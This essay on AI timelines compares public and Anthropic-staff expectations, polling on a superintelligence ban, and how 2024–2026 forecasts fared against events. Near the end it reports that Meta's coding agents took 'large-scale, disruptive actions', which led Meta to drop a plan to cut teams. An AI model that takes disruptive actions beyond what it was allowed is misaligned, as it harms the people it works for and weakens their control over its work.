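How much people would lose from the proposed prohibition on superintelligence also depends on when it could be built. If nobody can build it before 2060, a ban in 2026 deprives people of very little until then, but if somebody could build it in 2028, the ban prevents a great danger and may also give up great benefits. The danger prevented and the benefits lost both rise and fall with the probability that superintelligence could be built soon. Apart from the cost of enforcement, the case for a ban therefore depends on whether the danger outweighs the benefits,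 and a supporter can argue about that without any view on timing.

This works only if the ban leaves ordinary AI alone. There is no agreed point at which AI becomes superintelligence, so a cautious regulator would have to stop companies well before they reached it. People would then lose, perhaps for decades, useful systems that were never going to be superintelligent. The vaguer that point is, the more supporters of a ban need to say about when they expect AI to reach it.

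### What Americans expect by 2030

Anthropic has asked the American public and its own staff most of the same questions about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The two groups answered under different conditions, as Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains in a detailed Korean summary:

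| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| When | 11–23 August 2026 | 9–12 August 2026 |
| Number | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| How | Online panel that people choose to join | Internal company poll, all departments |
| Weighting | To match the adult population | None |
| Years asked about | 2027 for half, 2030 for the other half | 2030 |
| "Don't know" | Offered | Not offered, but staff could skip questions |

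Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left out those answers. The 39% is therefore a share of people who gave an opinion, and would be between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. The panel also excludes people who don't use the internet, who may well expect less of AI.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Confusion between the two also affected the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would reasonably answer no.

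Anthropic's staff are an even more unusual group, because people who think AI will change everything are more likely to apply there, and many employees own shares that will be worth more if they are right. They also use the newest models all day. The survey can't show how much each of these influences affects their answers. Park notes that the researchers repeatedly say the staff's answers are not a company forecast.

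The two groups differ more about their own jobs. Sacher and colleagues found that only 5% of US workers think AI could do four fifths or more of their present job by 2030, while over half of the staff think so about theirs. On average, the staff expect AI to be able to handle 75% of their working hours, while US workers expect 28%.

The public therefore finds it much easier to imagine AI winning a Nobel Prize than doing their job. These views can be consistent, since a discovery in chemistry wouldn't help a machine run a nursery. But they resemble the result of Grace's surveys, in which researchers gave far later dates for occupations than for tasks. The kind of work people do also matters. Anthropic employs many programmers, and AI is better at programming than at most jobs, so some of the gap would probably remain even if everyone agreed about how fast AI was improving.

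Sacher and colleagues ask whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about its future abilities or about how those abilities will spread. Their results mostly point to different expectations about ability and about how much time AI saves. The staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the strength of this link is very similar. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

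Public opinion may already be changing. The polling company Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. That was the largest change on any question and more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Both rounds took place before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but some respondents would surely count that proof as a Nobel-level discovery if asked today.

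### Concern without a calendar

Other polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but most don't cover timing. The Axios and CivicScience index for October 2026, based on more than 7,300 adults, put sentiment about AI at 42 out of 100, which counts as negative. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports that people expect AI to help the economy grow without adding jobs. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, an Anthropic poll of 51,993 people in late 2025 found widespread fear of losing jobs and the habit of independent thought.

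An Elon University poll in May 2026 included a question about timing. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 18% of adults thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it would never significantly affect them. Influencing a daily routine is a much lower bar than outperforming people, since a phone that plans a commute could meet it.

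In the same poll, respondents had to choose between a statement that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks" and one that AI will free people from most routine tasks. While 64% chose the first, this does not show that two thirds of Americans expect AI to replace people in most tasks, because respondents who expected neither outcome had no way to say so.

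Support for restrictions doesn't seem to depend on expecting AI to arrive soon. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its proposed prohibition and 5% support for the status quo. The polling company, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Belief in short timelines was at a low point then, and Wiblin recalls how "bearish" the world was about AI that October. If people had wanted a ban only because they thought superintelligence was imminent, support should have been lower at that time. However, most Americans weren't following the debate about timelines, and a group that campaigns for a ban paid for the poll.

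*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of them may expect AI to outperform humans soon, while others may just think the companies are careless, and answers to a single policy question can't distinguish the two.

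To find out whether including a date in a warning changes people's opinions, a pollster would have to vary only the date. One random group could read a warning that AI may outperform people at most tasks by 2027, a second the same warning with 2045, and a third a version with no year. All three could then answer the same questions about how worried they are and which policies they support. It would be worth asking the first group again in 2028. If AI still doesn't outperform people at most tasks by then, their answers would show how much a missed date reduces trust.

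## How recent forecasts compare with what happened

Some of the dates in AI forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have now passed. In October 2026, Todd reviewed about 18 months of forecasts, many of them Todd's own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The time-horizon medians in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

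| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
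| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains problems from programming contests. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both, and AI still reached both forecast scores a year early. The panel's time-horizon forecasts became outdated even faster. When panelists began answering on 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was an hour and a half. METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

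Revenue also exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, however. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, TechCrunch reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

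One group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of people who had chosen to forecast AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were about right on RE-Bench, somewhat low on the computer-use test OSWorld (60% against 72.6%), and 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. However, some of them answered after a large jump in the FrontierMath score. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median forecast up to then for the end of 2025, and that people who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and could see all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

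Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also underrated small gains in low benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve, which is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

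Scores can't keep doubling near the top, so the odds of success are a better measure there. On FrontierMath, the odds went from 1 to 49 in late 2024 to 2 to 3 at the end of 2025, and then to almost 16 to 1 in September 2026. They doubled five times in about a year, then four and a half times in about nine months. That is only a modest increase in pace, but it looks like a sudden leap in the score, which rose by 38 points in the first period and 54 in the second.

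### The problem that was due in 2054

The forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, and Mowshowitz credits it to Claude and Levent Alpoge.

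Todd had forecast a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. One event can't refute that forecast, because events with a 7% probability should happen about one time in 14. But Todd calls the forecast "woefully off", and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this. In an interview on 17 July 2025, he said that "world class mathematicians" based on AI would probably emerge within a year (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He reasoned that mathematics and programming use much smaller languages than ordinary speech and need no data from the real world, so AI can keep practising as long as it has electricity. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

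Ten months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. On 21 July 2026, four days after the year in Schmidt's forecast ended, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. The result had been checked by the next morning, and the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the magazine it was "a big day".

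Schmidt never defined a world-class mathematician, and someone could object that a mathematician must also choose good problems and write clear papers. The mathematician Daniel Litt made a more modest forecast that is easier to check. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he expected AI to resolve "mildly interesting conjectures" within a year, meaning conjectures that somebody had stated in print and that had really interested at least one person. The results of 2026 went far beyond his forecast.

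Schmidt was right about what AI could do in mathematics, but he overestimated how quickly employers would replace people. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports his forecast about jobs, which did not come true.

Marcus has since made a better argument, objecting in a post on X to the assumption that success on "highly verifiable problems in math" carries over to everything else. Cotra's predictions for 2026 offer a small test of this. In January, Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one and about a 20% chance of doing the other by the end of the year. If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by then (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

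By mid-August, AI had completed about four of the milestones, according to Cotra's review in Planned Obsolescence (2026). It had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably made a passable visual novel, and done mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not written it up well enough. Cotra estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra couldn't tell whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra also notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. These results support Marcus's narrower point, since AI was far ahead of the forecast in mathematics but roughly on schedule in logistics.

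### Which forecasters came closest

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Superforecasters may now expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons by December than the experts did. They also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks in 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

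Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared it with events using a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means AI is advancing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In February they put the multiplier at about 0.65 for numerical predictions and found most of the others on pace. By August, the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9. At that pace, AI had covered the scenario's first 11 to 14 months in the 16 months since April 2025, leaving it two to five months behind.

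The multiplier depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, grouping them into categories first gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives more weight to categories with more predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first, which made their scenario look less accurate.

Naam thinks *AI 2027* was far off. The time horizon in the scenario is 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on tasks inside the company, and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or more than two years of progress if each doubling takes four months. The scenario's horizon extends METR's trend on tidy tasks, while Naam compares it with messier work inside companies. Progress can therefore be a few months behind *AI 2027* on the scenario's own measures but years behind on the work it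 describes.

### Musk's and Altman's deadlines

Company leaders do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, the website had settled five of 11 well-known predictions. Only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. Three of the failed predictions came from company leaders. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code.

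The original statements by Musk and Altman were less certain than those labels. Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because Altman wrote "may", his statement can't strictly be proved wrong, although readers would reasonably have taken it as a prediction.

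Altman's timing was fairly good if coding agents count, since tens of thousands of programmers became convinced of their value in December 2025. It is harder to argue that agents had changed what companies produced by then.

Musk has repeatedly pushed back his predicted date. By October 2025, he was predicting AGI in 2025 or 2026 (Fortune, 2025), and in 2026 he said AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. The milestones differ a little, but between 2024 and 2026 the latest year he allowed became three years later, so the wait he predicted was about as long in 2026 as it had been in 2024.

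The verdict on the fifth settled prediction depends heavily on who grades it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, as he had predicted.

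### How a missed deadline can be a near hit

Todd and AI Forecast Ledger disagree about company leaders largely because they use different rules. Under a deadline rule, a claim that comes true a week late is as wrong as one that never does. Todd's rule of thumb concerns how late it was, which a ratio can express:

lateness = time the event took ÷ time the forecaster gave it

If something promised in six months takes 18, its lateness is 3. Suppose a chief executive makes ten claims with lateness between 1.1 and 3. All ten miss their deadlines, but none is wildly wrong, and a listener who doubled each promised time would have predicted the timing fairly well.

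| Forecast | Time given | Time taken | Lateness | Deadline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (applied to Anthropic's own) | 6 months | About 12 months | 2 | Missed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 21 months | At least 33 months | At least 1.5 | Missed |
| Researchers: famous mathematics problem, read as "by 2054" | About 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 | Met |

The main fault of the deadline rule is that a forecast counts as wrong only if its date is too early. In the last row, the researchers expected the event to take about 17 times as long as it did, but a strict grader would still mark "by 2054" as correct.

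Lateness has its own faults. Nobody can calculate it until the event happens, so Musk's figure of 1.5 is a minimum that rises every month. It also understates the error in long forecasts. If someone predicts AGI within five years and it takes 15, the lateness is only 3, but anyone who planned around the forecast has been wrong for a decade. Todd's rule concerns claims about the next six months, and there is little evidence that it works for longer ones. Applying it to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI in about two years would give a range from early 2027 to early 2031, wide enough to include the median forecasts of people who strongly disagree.

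Forecasters outside the AI companies also often predict the right events too early. State of AI Report (2026), the audit page of the annual review, attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction". In 2018 the review predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. The review marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

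### What makes a forecast gradable

The review has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half. Each prediction is supposed to have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline".

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists one of last year's failed forecasts, which was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents that complete purchases, and that spending on AI agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Neither threshold was shown to have been met. Lee considers this the most useful of the year's predictions, because its specific numbers made it possible to see that shopping by AI agents had begun but was still small.

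Even a precise prediction can be graded too leniently. In 2021 the review predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model it cites as proof scored 89.53%, below the record of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters. The review marked the prediction right, although by its own rules the prediction was at best partly right. In October it also graded a prediction about the November 2026 elections, before anyone knew the results.

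The prediction "AGI 2027" gives a deadline but doesn't say what event or threshold would count as AGI. Another of the new predictions, that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, can be checked by reading the card companies' rules. Adopting the LEAP panel's definition, which includes a threshold of 90% of tasks and a limit on cost, would have made "AGI 2027" equally easy to check. Lee defends leaving AGI undefined on the grounds that nobody agrees on what it means and that choosing a definition largely decides the answer. This is a fair point about AGI, but separate forecasts for several definitions could have avoided the problem.

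The review's predictions also lack probabilities. Getting 48% right would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance and terrible if each had an 80% chance. The audit page acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that predictions of nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

A sceptic's high score may partly reflect safe predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. His first prediction for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. A forecaster can get many such predictions right and still miss something like AI's progress in mathematics.

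### Few questions and shared mistakes

Five settled predictions are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy. Even if they were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. But AI Forecast Ledger says it collects the "loudest" predictions, and people usually get attention by making extreme claims, which are more likely to fail.

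Todd's selection of questions leans the other way. Todd had argued since March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and several of the questions are about mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated range, and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too slow. Better reasoning models raised both scores, so the two errors largely share one cause.

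Forecasters also make the same mistakes as each other. In 2025, several of the leading forecasters FutureSearch followed moved their dates later, and only Todd moved earlier. In early 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier. When many people read the same news and adjust together, their agreement adds little evidence. If progress slows unexpectedly, most forecasters will probably be too optimistic at the same time, and Todd's ranking could reverse.

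Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of older AI forecasts from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

### More code without more software

Forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and revenue were too low, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now.

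AI can get much better at programming without a matching increase in finished software. A study covered by Ars Technica in October, and listed in AI Forecast Ledger's news digest, found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. In that case, a better score on a programming benchmark adds to the code waiting for review. Meta ran into a different problem when it planned to cut some teams by 60% and give more work to agents. It scrapped the plan, and AI Forecast Ledger quotes a report that Meta's agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

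There are signs that AI is affecting younger workers. The same digest lists a Stanford study that found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes workforce disruption as having "moved from prediction to reality". Total employment may not show such a fall if firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. But interest rates and earlier over-hiring can also reduce entry-level jobs, so the fall alone doesn't show that AI is doing the work beginners would have done.
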